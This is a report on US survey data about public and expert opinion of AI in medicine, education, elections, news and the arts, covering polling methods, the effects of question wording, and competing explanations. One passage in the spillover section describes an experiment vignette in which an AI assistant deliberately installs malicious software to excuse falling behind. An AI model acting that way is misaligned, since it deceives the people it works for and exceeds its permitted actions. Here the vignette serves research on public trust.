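# Public opinion on AI in medicine, education, politics, news and the arts

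## How surveys measure opinion on AI, and how medicine compares with other sectors

Americans are generally wary of artificial intelligence (AI), but their views vary by area of life. Few expect much good from it in elections, the news or personal relationships, and only somewhat more do in schools, at work or in the arts. In August 2024, Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan American research organisation, asked about ten areas of life, and medical care was the only one where more people thought AI would help than thought it would harm.

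Pew calls these areas sectors. A sector's level is the share of people who give a favourable answer about it. Medicine's lead is its level minus another sector's level on the same question. The two are easy to confuse, but if opinion of every sector becomes less favourable at once, medicine's level falls while its lead may stay the same.

### Samples, weights and margins of error

Pollsters question a few thousand adults and infer what the rest of the country thinks. This works best when people are selected at random rather than because they are eager to answer. In a probability sample, nearly everyone in the population has a known chance of selection. Pew maintains a standing group recruited this way, the American Trends Panel. It mails letters to a random selection of home addresses from a Postal Service file that covers an estimated 90% to 98% of the population. In each household, it selects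 the adult whose birthday comes next, because otherwise the most opinionated member would tend to volunteer. People who join take surveys regularly, nearly all of them online and a few by telephone.

An opt-in panel, by contrast, consists of people who signed themselves up. It is cheap, but its results can be very inaccurate. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026), a comparison of five American surveys, cites an opt-in poll in which 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. When Pew put the same question to its random panel, 3% agreed.

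People selected at random can still decline to answer. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) reports the response rates behind Pew's August 2024 survey. About 11% of the people Pew approached responded to a recruitment survey. Of those Pew then invited, 73% agreed to join the panel, and 40% of the joiners were still active by that August. Of the active members in the sample, 91% completed the questionnaire. Multiplying these rates gives an overall response rate of 3%.

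Pollsters usually correct an unrepresentative sample by weighting the answers. If young men make up 10% of the population but only 5% of respondents, the pollster counts each young man's answer twice. Pew weights by age, gender, education, race, party and many other traits, using census figures and other large surveys as benchmarks. Pollsters can only weight by traits that have a benchmark, and no census records how people feel about technology. If people who stay on survey panels also tend to like new gadgets, weighting will remove only part of the resulting bias. Pew does weight by how often people use the internet, which should help.

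The margin of error covers only the chance variation that comes from surveying a sample instead of the whole population. For Pew's August 2024 survey of 5,410 adults, it is plus or minus 1.6 percentage points. If Pew repeated the survey many times with new samples, about 95% of the results would fall within 1.6 points of the figure for the whole population. For a simple random sample, the margin is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share giving an answer and n is the number of people. With p at one half and n at 5,410, this gives 1.3 points. Pew's margin is wider mainly because Pew weights respondents unequally, which adds random error. For groups of about 2,700 people in the same survey, Pew's margin is a little over two points. The margin does not include error from badly worded questions, which can be much larger.

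### Three kinds of question

Pollsters ask questions about AI that sound alike but measure different things. Impact questions measure whether people expect AI to have a good or bad effect on a sector or on society. Comfort questions measure how people would feel if someone used AI on them or for them. Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini (2026), in *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare*, found that 60% of American adults were uncomfortable with using AI for healthcare tasks such as diagnosis and treatment, while 30% were comfortable. Role questions measure how large a part, if any, people think AI should play in a task. According to Axios' *Most Americans don't want AI doing everything* (2025), 74% of respondents in a Pew survey wanted AI to play a role in weather forecasting, and 70% said it should help detect financial crime.

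Someone can, without contradiction, expect AI to improve medicine over twenty years, want it used in drug research, and still dislike the idea of a machine reading their own scan next week. So subtracting the 30% who are comfortable with AI in healthcare from a share measured by a question about AI's impact doesn't show how many people changed their minds.

Medicine's lead over other sectors is only worth calculating within a battery, a set of items in one survey with the same wording and answer options. The wording may raise or lower the answers, but it affects every item, so a large difference between two items probably reflects the items themselves.

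### Pew's ten sectors

From 12 to 18 August 2024, Pew asked a set of questions that became the model for other surveys, and it published the results in April 2025. It asked respondents to think about the United States over the next 20 years, then asked "what impact do you think artificial intelligence (AI) will have on" each sector. The answer options ranged from very positive to very negative. There was also a middle option, "equally positive and negative", which draws people away from both ends, and a separate "not sure" option.

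Pew split its sample at random and asked each half about five of the ten sectors. One half, 2,701 people, answered questions about medical care, K-12 education (school from kindergarten to the end of secondary), elections, the economy and criminal justice. The other 2,709 answered questions about the arts, personal relationships, jobs, the environment and news. Within each half, Pew shuffled the order of the items and showed some people the positive end of the scale first and others the negative end. Comparisons between medicine and education therefore use answers from the same people, while comparisons between medicine and the arts use answers from two different groups. Because Pew assigned people to the groups at random, the second kind of comparison is also fair, though slightly noisier.

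| Sector | Public: positive | Public: equally positive and negative | Public: negative | Public: not sure | Experts: positive | Experts: negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical care | 44% | 21% | 19% | 17% | 84% | 4% |
| K-12 education | 24% | 23% | 34% | 19% | 61% | 20% |
| How people do their jobs | 23% | 27% | 36% | 13% | 73% | 9% |
| The economy | 21% | 26% | 31% | 22% | 69% | 9% |
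| Arts and entertainment | 20% | 25% | 39% | 16% | 48% | 28% |
| The environment | 20% | 25% | 25% | 30% | 36% | 38% |
| Criminal justice | 19% | 20% | 32% | 28% | 32% | 31% |
| The news people get | 10% | 23% | 51% | 16% | 18% | 56% |
| Elections | 9% | 17% | 50% | 23% | 11% | 61% |
| Personal relationships | 7% | 21% | 47% | 24% | 21% | 43% |

"Positive" and "negative" each combine the "very" and "somewhat" answers. Several of the combined figures are sums of two rounded percentages, so they may be off by one percentage point.

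With margins of error of about two points, the ranking of the six sectors from education (24%) to criminal justice (19%) deserves little weight, as does the order of news, elections and relationships at the bottom. The 20-point gap between medical care and education, which ranked second, is too large to be the result of sampling error. Fewer people expected a very positive effect in any sector, but medical care again led with 16%, compared with 6% for education and 5% or less for everything else.

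A low positive share can mean that people fear harm from AI or that they haven't thought about it. The environment and the arts tie at 20% positive, but 39% expected AI to harm the arts and only 25% expected it to harm the environment, where 30% had no view. Among people who expected either a positive or a negative effect, 44% were positive about the environment, which moves it up to second place, compared with 70% for medical care and 16% for news. The low shares for elections and news mostly reflect fear of harm. For elections, 30% expected a very negative effect, the largest share to choose either extreme for any sector.

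At most, the figures show that Americans were more hopeful than fearful about AI in medicine. The 44% who expected it to do good fell short of a majority, even allowing for a margin of error of just over two points. The other 56% or so were split almost equally between those who expected harm, those who expected as much harm as good, and those who didn't know. A narrow majority of men (54%) were positive about AI in medical care, compared with 34% of women.

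The same Pew survey asked whether AI today would do better or worse than the people whose job it is to do each of eight tasks. For making a medical diagnosis, 26% said better and 33% said worse, so hope for medical care over the next two decades did not rest on a general belief that AI already beats doctors. Medicine still had the highest share of "better" answers, as it had come first on the question about the next two decades, but the share was much lower this time. Driving, customer service and loan decisions ranked below it, and parole decisions came last at 10%.

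### What AI experts answered

Between August and October 2024, Pew asked 1,013 AI experts living in the United States the same questions. There is no register of AI experts to sample from, so McClain and colleagues listed 8,377 people who had presented or published at 21 AI conferences in 2023 and 2024, and found email addresses for 7,933 of them. The response rate was 12%. Pew had no benchmark for weighting the answers, so it left them unweighted, and they represent only the people who replied. Three-quarters of the respondents were men, two-thirds worked at a college or university, and 40% were students, so the survey used "expert" more broadly than the word suggests.

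The experts were far more hopeful than the public. On medical care, 84% of them expected a positive effect, 40 points more than among the public. The gap was wider on jobs (50 points) and the economy (48 points), but only eight points on news and two on elections. Being close to the technology seems to go with optimism about nearly everything except its effect on political information.

Both the experts and the public ranked medical care first. The experts ranked elections last, at 11%, while the public ranked them second from last, two points above personal relationships. Medicine stood out less among the experts, who rated it 11 points above jobs, their second choice. Majorities of the experts also expected good effects on the economy and on schools. Among the public, no area except medicine reached a quarter.

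The agreement between experts and the public makes it harder to attribute the public's ranking to ignorance of AI, since people who work on AI rank the top and bottom of the list in much the same way. The expert sample has more men than women, but this makes little difference. Among the experts, 89% of men and 72% of women were positive about medical care, so an even split would have lowered the overall figure only from 84% to about 80%. But a researcher who builds language models has no special knowledge of hospitals or polling stations, and may have picked up hopes for medicine from the same news stories as everyone else. The experts' answers are therefore stronger evidence that the ranking is widely shared than that it is correct.

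### The general mood in 2026

Opinion of AI as a whole is much less favourable than opinion of AI in medicine, as it was when Pew ran the battery in August 2024. At that time, 17% of adults expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over 20 years and 35% expected a negative one. Among the experts, the figures were 56% and 15%. In February 2026 Pew put nearly the same question to 5,119 adults. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 16% expected a positive effect and 40% a negative one, with 31% in the middle and 13% unsure. Pew had changed "the U.S." to "society", which may explain a little of the five-point rise in negative answers. Respondents were less negative about AI's effect on them personally, with 23% expecting a positive effect and 31% a negative one.

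Pew has asked every year since 2021 whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reports the results for every year.

| Answer | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned | 37% | 38% | 52% | 51% | 50% | 52% |
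| Both equally | 45% | 46% | 36% | 38% | 38% | 37% |
| More excited | 18% | 15% | 10% | 11% | 10% | 9% |

The national figure rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in June 2026, but almost all of the rise came between December 2022 and the summer of 2023, when ChatGPT was new to the public. It has hardly changed since. As Roser points out, Pew referred to "artificial intelligence computer programs" in 2021 and now writes "artificial intelligence (AI)". The new wording can't account for the jump, because the 2022 result is almost the same as the 2021 one. Pew asked its questions about individual sectors after the jump, when the public was about as worried as it is today, and 44% were still hopeful about medical care.

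The flat national figure also conceals opposite shifts among age groups. From 2024 to 2026, the share of adults under 30 who were more concerned than excited rose from 39% to 55%, while the share among those aged 50 to 64 fell from 56% to 47%. General questions about AI may not tell us much about opinion on medicine, because people who say they are worried about AI are probably not thinking of its medical uses. When Pew asked people in February 2026 what kind of AI first came to mind, 29% mentioned chatbots and 1% mentioned medicine or health care.

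Pew does not appear to have run the ten-sector battery a second time. The published results of its February 2026 survey don't include it, although Pew says it has held some questions back. In June 2026 Pew did repeat another question from the 2024 survey, and the share expecting AI to lead to fewer jobs in the country had risen from 64% to 71%. Medicine's lead in the ten-sector battery therefore rests on a single reading from August 2024, and any evidence that it has since grown or shrunk has to come from other questions and other pollsters.

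## Three explanations for medicine's better ratings

Medicine led education by 20 points in Pew's 2024 set of questions, and at least three explanations have some merit. The task explanation is that people judge AI by the job it does, and medicine has many jobs they are glad to see it do. The wording explanation is that pollsters produced much of the lead by asking about medicine in a way that encourages hope. The spillover explanation is that distrust of AI has not yet spread to medicine but eventually will. Spillover is mostly a forecast of how the lead will end, and it explains less about how the lead arose.

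### The task explanation

As an argument, it runs like this:

1. People judge uses of AI separately and don't apply one general opinion to all of them.
2. They welcome AI where they value the goal and the work consists of analysing data. They reject it where human judgement, authorship or contact is the point of the activity.
3. Almost everyone values the goal of medicine, and much of its work is analysis. Elections, news, art and personal relationships depend more on human judgement, authorship or contact.
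4. So people expect more good from AI in medicine than in those other sectors.

Pew Research Center's *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* describes its results in nearly these terms, contrasting "deep analytical tasks" in science, finance and medicine with "more personal aspects of life". In the June 2025 survey behind it, 66% of adults wanted AI to play at least a small role in developing new medicines, while 73% wanted it to play no role in advising people about their faith in God.

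Eileen Yam, who directs Pew's research on science and society, told the careers charity 80,000 Hours in an interview that her team wanted a list that ran from personal matters to impersonal ones and varied in how much harm a mistake would do. So Pew had the contrast in mind before it ran the survey. People could still have answered differently, but a list with weather forecasting at one end and religious advice at the other has few tasks that are hard to place. Mental health support is one of them, and the public was split on it, with 46% wanting AI to play some role and 36% wanting it to play none. That fits the task explanation fairly well, because therapy is part of medicine but consists largely of human contact.

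Jackson Lu of MIT and his colleagues have a stricter version, which they tested against more than 160 earlier studies. MIT Sloan's *Why people favor AI in certain domains but not others* gives their two conditions, which are that people think AI is more capable than a human at the task and that they think the task doesn't call for a personal approach. Lu says in MIT's *How we really judge AI* that people favour AI only when both conditions hold. Forecasting a product's sales meets both. AI is at least as good as doctors at diagnosing skin cancer, but that task fails the second condition because people want a diagnosis to take account of them as individuals.

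Medicine's lead is hard to explain with Lu's theory. Only about a quarter of Americans thought AI would diagnose better than a doctor, so diagnosis fails the capability condition for most people too, yet medical care still ranked first among the areas Pew asked about.

Part of the explanation may be that Lu's studies compared AI with a human, while Pew's survey questions did not. In *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, Biały, Elliot and Meckin (2025) reviewed 251 studies and concluded that people tend to support AI where they think it adds to human abilities, and become sceptical where they think it replaces human judgement or threatens their rights. The review gives medical diagnostics as an example of AI that people support, whereas Lu counts it among the uses they do not welcome. The two findings are consistent if people distinguish between a doctor who uses an AI tool and an AI that replaces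 the doctor.

The "valued goal" in premise 2 is a weaker point in the argument. People also value good schools and fair elections, so the goal can't be what sets medicine apart. The difference has to lie in the kind of work, which makes education the difficult comparison, since marking tests and spotting pupils who have fallen behind are also analytical tasks. A defender of the argument has to claim that people see teaching mainly as a relationship and medicine mainly as a technical problem. Perhaps they do, but Pew didn't ask about this in that set of questions.

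### The wording explanation

The premises here concern how people answer surveys:

1. Many people have no settled opinion about AI in a particular sector, so they judge whatever example comes to mind.
2. A question about medical care over the next 20 years brings cures to mind. A question about your own doctor relying on AI brings mistakes to mind.
3. The evidence for medicine's lead comes mainly from questions about medical care in general, over a long period.
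4. So the lead is largely a product of the question.

No survey methodologist appears to have defended this whole argument, though several have defended parts of it. Lau and Nugroho's *How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI* describes how the polling company tested draft questions with 48 people in Colombia, India, South Africa and the United Kingdom in late 2025. When interviewers asked what AI meant to them, people generally talked about chatbots. Some wanted to give one answer for themselves and another for everyone else, or one for AI today and another for AI in the future. Pew's impact question on medical care differs from its comfort questions on both points, since it covers the whole country over 20 years and they cover the respondent's own treatment.

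Yam accepts that people read Pew's items in different ways. She called the one about identifying criminal suspects "a little bit of a Rorschach test". She said Pew often leaves its items undefined on purpose, to learn what people read into them.

*What Do People Really Think About AI?*, by the research group Second Raven, provides more direct evidence. In October 2025 the group asked 500 American adults whether products and services that use AI have more benefits than drawbacks. An AI interviewer then asked them what they had been thinking about. Among those who had considered only the effects on individuals, 62% agreed that the benefits were greater and 10% disagreed. Among the 36% of respondents who had considered effects on society, 31% agreed and 39% disagreed.

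Second Raven concludes that what people had in mind determined their answers. This conclusion is too strong, because people weren't randomly assigned to think about one thing or the other. Someone who already dislikes AI may bring up job losses to justify the answer. Also, people in Second Raven's survey who thought about individuals were more favourable, whereas the wording explanation requires that thinking about one's own treatment makes people less favourable to AI in medicine. Second Raven's result therefore supports premise 1 but not premise 2.

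Premise 2 has some support. IT-Online, a technology news site, reported an earlier Pew survey in which 60% of adults said they would be uncomfortable if their health care provider relied on AI to diagnose disease and recommend treatments. In *Public perceptions of AI-driven decision-making in healthcare* (2026), 3,915 people were more inclined to call automated health care decisions risky (average rating 4.82) than helpful (3.51). Both results show that people think about risk when a question puts AI in charge of treatment, but the idea that they think about cures when they read "medical care" remains a guess.

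The most serious objection to the wording explanation is that Pew used the same words and the same 20-year period for all ten sectors. If a distant date makes people hopeful, it should have made them hopeful about schools and elections too. The wording could still explain the difference, but only if it brings a hopeful example to mind for medicine and a worrying one for other sectors. The obvious reason it would do so is that people think AI is suited to finding cures, which is the task explanation.

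The remaining, narrower claim is that medicine's lead is specific to questions about AI's impact, and would shrink or disappear if a pollster asked the same people how comfortable they are with AI in each sector. A little evidence suggests that the lead doesn't depend on Pew's exact wording. In a 2016 poll that Biały and colleagues cite, 44% of Americans picked health care as the field most likely to benefit from AI. But asking which field will benefit also encourages hopeful answers, so this poll is a weak test.

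The unfavourable answers may instead be the misleading ones. In *Not all AI is created equal*, Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) combined two decades of experiments on how consumers respond to AI, with 76,142 participants. On average, people were slightly averse to it, by about a fifth of a standard deviation (the usual measure of how widely answers spread). The aversion was smaller in more realistic experiments, and the researchers call resistance to AI "often an artifact of how researchers study it". If that holds for patients, people who tell a pollster that they would hate their doctor to use AI may mind much less at an actual appointment.

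### The spillover explanation

On this view medicine's better ratings are on loan, and the argument for it is about trust:

1. Few people can judge the AI that hospitals use, so their opinion of it depends on their trust in medicine and in AI generally.
2. People tend to think of AI systems as one group, so bad conduct by one lowers their opinion of the others.
3. Distrust of AI and of the companies that make it is growing.
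4. So opinion of AI in medicine will fall towards opinion of AI elsewhere.

The best evidence for premise 2 comes from two experiments in *The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2024). In the first, 720 people read about an office assistant, which was either a chatbot or a human. The assistant either deliberately downloaded malicious software, to have an excuse for falling behind with its work, or installed ordinary software. People who read about the malicious software thought worse of the assistant and of its group (chatbot assistants or human assistants in general). The effect on opinions of the group was about as strong for humans as for chatbots.

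In the second experiment, with 684 people, the assistant had a name, and the researchers asked about all AIs and all humans. The AI's misconduct still lowered people's opinion of AIs in general, but the human's misconduct didn't lower their opinion of humans in general. Manoli and colleagues suggest that people see AIs as more alike than humans are. Familiarity may also matter, since everyone has met thousands of humans and one more bad one barely changes their opinion. In that case, the effect could weaken as people become familiar with more AI systems.

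Other research supports this. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) describes a "one bad apple" effect, in which people who had seen one algorithm perform badly became less willing to use unrelated ones. It calls such spillovers "a robust phenomenon". These experiments measured opinions of AIs in general, or willingness to use another algorithm, shortly after people had encountered a bad example. None was about medicine, so they don't show whether a scandal over a chatbot would change someone's view of software that reads X-rays, or for how long.

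Biały and colleagues suggest that trust in diagnostic AI may come partly from trust in the health system itself, which supports premise 1. This could protect medicine's ratings, because people who trust their hospital may trust any AI it buys. The second danger is that a loss of faith in hospitals could lower those ratings even if nothing changed in the AI industry, since the review found that people who distrust institutions tend to extend that distrust to AI.

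Premise 3 is the weakest. General concern about AI jumped in 2023 but has barely changed since, and a year after the jump medical care still rated well in Pew's set of questions. Pew had not asked that question before, so nobody can tell whether hope for medicine had already fallen. In the experiments that Zehnle and colleagues combined, aversion to AI also declined over time, especially in judgements of its competence. This doesn't refute the premise, because people can think AI competent and still distrust the companies that sell it, but distrust isn't growing on every measure.

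Second Raven comes closest to making the forecast. It predicts that opinion of AI will worsen as people see more of it in hiring, credit, policing and elections, and so start to think about its effects on society. This prediction is about AI in general, and applying it to medicine goes beyond what the paper says.

### The hype-cycle forecast

In a survey commissioned by Ohio State University Wexner Medical Center (2026), 42% of American adults were open to AI as part of their care, down from 52% in 2024. Ravi Tripathi, a doctor and the centre's chief health informatics officer, attributes the fall to the "natural hype cycle of any kind of technology". The consulting firm Gartner popularised the term "hype cycle" for a pattern in which expectations of a new technology rise sharply, collapse, and then recover to a realistic level. Tripathi argues that people first imagined AI would solve every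 medical problem and are now learning where it helps and where it has no place. He expects support to rise again over the next two to five years, as AI becomes an ordinary part of health care.

The first half of this is plausible. In the same survey, 51% of adults said they had relied on AI for an important health decision without consulting a professional, so many people have had the chance to discover its limits. Tripathi offers no evidence for the recovery beyond the general pattern, and the pattern has exceptions. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Yam for 80,000 Hours, looked into public opinion of two earlier technologies. Americans liked nuclear power in the 1950s and 1960s and began to turn against it around the time of the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island power station in Pennsylvania. Genetic engineering made people nervous from the start and continued to do so as it became common.

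### What each explanation predicts

Few of the people quoted above spell out what would prove them wrong. The predictions in this table follow from their premises.

| | Different question types | Other countries | Change over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Answers follow the task: high for drug research, low for counselling, on impact, comfort and role questions alike | Much the same ranking of sectors, even where levels differ | Medicine's lead holds while AI does analysis, and shrinks if AI starts to replace doctors |
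| Wording | A large lead on impact questions, and little or none on comfort questions | The lead appears where pollsters use Pew's wording and fades where they ask about the respondent's own care | Little change while the wording stays the same |
| Spillover | Favourable answers on medicine fall on every type of question | Medicine's level is lower where people distrust AI and institutions more | Medicine's level falls faster than other sectors' levels, so its lead shrinks |
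| Hype cycle | Openness falls as people discover AI's limits, then recovers | Countries that adopted medical AI early recover early | Medicine's level recovers between about 2028 and 2031 |

The task and wording explanations can both be true. A question's wording may determine which use of AI people think of, and they then judge that use on its merits. *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025), a review of mostly American and British research, reports that results depend heavily on how pollsters frame a question and that support varies widely with the domain and the task. Answers to comfort questions could help distinguish the two explanations. If people are as uneasy about AI in their child's classroom as in their own treatment, that would support the wording explanation, whereas if they are still more comfortable with AI in medicine when every question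 is personal, that would support the task explanation.

Polls abroad are of limited help. Both explanations predict that medicine will come first in any foreign poll that uses a translation of Pew's questions, so only a different kind of question can separate them. The spillover explanation is hard to test abroad for another reason. Dreksler and colleagues found that people in China and India are often more optimistic about AI than Americans and Britons. In an optimistic country, medicine's lead may be small because people rate other sectors highly too, so a small lead is evidence of spillover only where medicine's own rating is also low.

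Spillover could also be true alongside either of the other two explanations, since a lead that began with the task or the wording could still shrink. It competes instead with the hype cycle. Both imply that medicine's ratings should be falling now, and the recovery that would distinguish them isn't due before 2028. Until then, one test is whether medicine's lead shrinks, as spillover predicts. If every sector is going through the same hype cycle, the lead should stay roughly the same while medicine's ratings fall. Another test is who changes their mind first. On Tripathi's account, it should be people who tried AI for their health and were disappointed. If the change comes mainly from people who have never used AI for their health but have lost faith in AI companies, spillover is the better explanation.

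## How the wording of a question changes the answer

In August 2024, Pew found that more than twice as many Americans expected AI to help medical care as expected it to do harm. In March 2026, a national Quinnipiac University poll found the two groups almost equal in size. The pollsters asked different questions, so it is unclear how much of the difference comes from wording and how much, if any, from a change in opinion.

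### Pew and Quinnipiac on health care

Pew Research Center (2025) asked about AI's impact on "medical care" over the next 20 years and offered both a middle option and "not sure".

Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 1,397 adults by telephone to choose whether, "when it comes to" health care, AI will "do more good than harm" or "do more harm than good". The 2025 poll of the same name gave 1,562 adults the same choice about "medical advances".

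| Poll | Term used | Favourable | In between | Unfavourable | No view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, August 2024 | medical care | 44% | 21% | 19% | 17% |
| Quinnipiac University, April 2025 | medical advances | 59% | not offered | 24% | 17% |
| Quinnipiac University, March 2026 | health care | 43% | not offered | 45% | 13% |

The favourable share was almost the same in Pew's August 2024 poll (44%) and Quinnipiac's March 2026 poll (43%). It was also similar among men (54% and 51%) and among women (34% and 35%). But Pew offered a neutral answer and Quinnipiac did not, and some of Quinnipiac's 43% would probably have chosen one. The matching figures therefore suggest that people were less hopeful in 2026, or that they responded less favourably to the term "health care" than to "medical care".

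The most obvious cause of the higher unfavourable share in Quinnipiac's poll is that it offered no middle option. In Pew's survey, 38% of people were neutral or unsure, while only 13% gave no opinion in Quinnipiac's, so the share who took a side was 25 percentage points higher. The unfavourable share was 26 points higher. The missing option could explain nearly all of that difference, but only if almost everyone who would have given a neutral answer chose the unfavourable one instead.

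The gap between Pew's and Quinnipiac's results probably comes largely from Pew's middle option. If the people who chose it had split in the same proportions as those who took a side, Pew would have found about 59% positive and 25% negative. Quinnipiac's April 2025 poll, which had no middle option, found 59% and 24%. The match may be partly luck, because the polls also used different phrases, and "medical advances" is more appealing than "medical care".

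Polls on AI in general give mixed evidence about how neutral people answer when there is no middle option. In February 2026, Pew Research Center (2026) asked about AI's impact on people personally, with a middle option, and found 23% positive and 31% negative. A month later, Quinnipiac University asked about people's day-to-day lives, with no middle option, and found that 34% expected more good and 55% more harm. The total share choosing a side was 35 points higher in the Quinnipiac poll, and the harm answer accounted for about two-thirds of that difference.

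A survey by the polling company Ipsos (2026) suggests the opposite. In autumn 2025, it let people say that they were mostly excited about AI but somewhat concerned, or mostly concerned but somewhat excited, but not that they were equally both. Among Americans, 33% chose the excited option and 66% the concerned one. Pew's yearly question, which does allow "equally", had found 10% and 50% a few months earlier, so here the excited side gained more.

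For health care, these different ways of dividing the neutral group suggest that the missing option accounts for 8 to 17 of the 26 extra points, and the rest must have other causes.

One difference between the two polls is when they were taken. Quinnipiac University asked about day-to-day life in the same words in both years, and the share expecting more harm than good from AI rose from 44% to 55%, while the share expecting more good than harm fell from 38% to 34%. Answers about education moved by similar amounts. If opinion of AI in medicine moved as much, about 55% would have expected more good than harm from AI in "medical advances" in March 2026, and about 35% the reverse. The figures for "health care" were 43% and 45%, so the change of term would account for the remaining gap of 10 points or more on each side.

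The change of term could plausibly matter that much. "Medical advances" describes something good and suggests that AI would help discover cures. In the United States, "health care" also covers insurers and bills, and in the April 2025 poll 71% of people were not comfortable with AI screening health insurance claims. Pew's "medical care" probably falls between the two. But this estimate assumes that opinion of AI in medicine worsened at the same rate as opinion of AI in daily life. If it worsened faster, the change of term mattered less. Either way, the drop from 59% to 43% can't be used to measure declining hope, because Quinnipiac changed what it asked about.

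Telephone interviewing probably did little to raise the unfavourable share. Quinnipiac also polled by telephone in April 2025, when only 24% expected harm. People are often a little more positive with a live interviewer than on a web form, which would lower the unfavourable share.

The effects of two smaller differences are harder to judge. Pew asked about the next 20 years, while Quinnipiac gave no time frame. Pew also shuffled the order of its sectors, while Quinnipiac's questionnaire lists health care after daily life and education, where majorities expected harm. Someone who has just said twice that AI will do harm may repeat that answer out of habit, or may welcome a chance to say something more positive.

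Together, these causes can explain why only the unfavourable share changed. Removing the middle option adds people to both shares. Worsening opinion and the broader term "health care" then move people from the favourable share to the unfavourable one, so the favourable share stays roughly the same while the unfavourable share grows.

A split-sample experiment would measure the effect of each cause. A pollster would give random halves of one sample different wordings in the same week, so any difference in answers would come from the wording or from chance. Neither Pew nor Quinnipiac did this for health care. Despite the differences between their surveys, medicine led education in both, by 20 points in Pew's and 16 in Quinnipiac's, which suggests that the lead does not depend on Pew's exact words. However, both pollsters asked about impact, so neither result shows what would happen with questions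 about comfort.

### General opinion in five surveys

Roser compared five American surveys from 2026 about AI in general. Each used a probability sample of between 1,320 and 3,488 adults. The pollsters were Pew, Quinnipiac, Gallup with Bentley University, the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania, and Ipsos for ABC News and the *Washington Post*. Negative answers outnumbered positive ones in all five surveys.

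In Pew's and Gallup's surveys, which offered a middle option, 9% of people gave a positive answer, compared with 34% in Quinnipiac's, which didn't offer one. Negative answers outnumbered positive ones by nearly six to one in Pew's survey and by about 1.6 to one in Quinnipiac's. Someone who saw only Pew's 9% would badly underestimate how many Americans see some good in AI.

Five pollsters asked about AI in different ways and all found that Americans are more negative than positive about it, so that finding is about as secure as polling can make it. Polls on AI in medicine don't agree in the same way. Pew found far more positive than negative views, while Quinnipiac found nearly equal numbers of each.

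Answers also change when a poll asks about excitement and concern separately. Quinnipiac University found that 35% of adults were very or somewhat excited about AI and 80% were very or somewhat concerned. Those figures add up to 115%, so at least 15% were both. Pew asks people to weigh the two feelings against each other, and most of those who feel some excitement aren't in its "more excited" group.

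The wording of a middle option may also matter. "Equally positive and negative" describes a mixed effect, while "neither positive nor negative" sounds more like no effect. In February 2026, 31% chose "equally" when Pew asked about AI's impact on society, and 16% were positive. A month earlier, in YouGov's *Acceptability of AI Uses* (2026), 18% chose "neither" and 26% were positive. The label may not be the reason for the difference, because YouGov uses an opt-in online panel and its question didn't mention a 20-year horizon.

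People don't always choose "equal" as often as they do in Pew's surveys. In YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), 20% said AI's benefits and drawbacks for society were about equal, 25% said the benefits were greater, 36% said the drawbacks were greater, and 19% didn't know.

Pollsters don't always treat the middle answer on a scale as neutral. *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) reports a University of Wisconsin-Madison survey of 2,519 adults from October 2025. Asked how beneficial AI would be for society, 49.5% chose "somewhat beneficial", the third of five answers. The share of Americans who expected AI to benefit society can accurately be reported as 75%, if "somewhat" counts as favourable, or as 25.5%, if only the top two answers count.

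### Definitions and names

Pollsters often explain what AI is, using examples, before they ask about it. In the survey by Eom and colleagues, everyone read a long explanation before answering any questions about AI's risks. It mentioned self-driving cars, face recognition in photo apps, and film and music recommendations, as well as uses in medical research, the military and law enforcement. People also read that some AI systems work "without human supervision" and "can replace humans for many tasks".

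Everyone saw the same definition, so it isn't clear which way it pushed the answers. A comparison group that saw no definition would have shown its effect. The examples in the definition could also affect sectors differently. A mention of medical research might raise hopes for medicine but not for schools or the arts, which would widen medicine's lead.

Shorter definitions also vary. Quinnipiac University describes AI as technology that lets computers do human tasks such as creating text and images and making decisions. Until 2026, Pew Research Center's question about how much people had heard of AI used the examples of recognising speech or pictures, which are much less alarming than making decisions. Pew then dropped the definition from that question. The share who had heard a lot about AI was 47% in June 2025 and 48% the following February, so the change made no visible difference. But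 a definition is more likely to sway people when they judge whether AI is good or bad than when they answer a factual question about whether they have heard of it.

The name of the technology may also affect answers. "Computer program" sounds more ordinary than "artificial intelligence", and "algorithm" may make people think of social media feeds. Pew's switch from "computer programs" to "AI" in its yearly question on concern is a poor test of this, because opinion may have changed between the surveys.

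Eom and colleagues provide a closer comparison because they asked the same people about AI and about generative AI, the kind that produces text and images. Fewer people gave high ratings to the risks and benefits for society when asked about generative AI. For risk, 48.6% chose one of the top two levels for AI and 40.3% did so for generative AI. For benefit, the figures were 25.5% and 21.7%.

Some of that drop may come from the answer options. In the published tables, the top two answers are "mostly risky" and "very risky" for the question about AI, but "very risky" and "extremely risky" for the one about generative AI. If people saw those labels, they needed a stronger opinion to choose one of the top two answers about generative AI. The report's summary uses "very or extremely" for both questions, so it isn't clear which labels people saw.

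### Effects on society and effects on oneself

Americans worry more about what AI will do to society than about what it will do to them. Eom and colleagues found that 48.6% rated AI's risk to society at one of the top two levels, compared with 34.7% when asked about risk to "the average American" and 24.1% when asked about risk to "you personally". Expected benefits hardly differed, at 25.5%, 22.7% and 25.3%. The pattern is the same for jobs. In Quinnipiac University's March 2026 poll, 70% of adults expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, but only 30% of workers were concerned that it might make their own job obsolete.

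Survey results differ on whether people are more hopeful about AI's effect on themselves or on society. Pew Research Center found more people positive about the effect on themselves, whereas in an Ipsos survey 55% of Americans thought society as a whole was likely to benefit from AI and 49% thought the same of "people like me".

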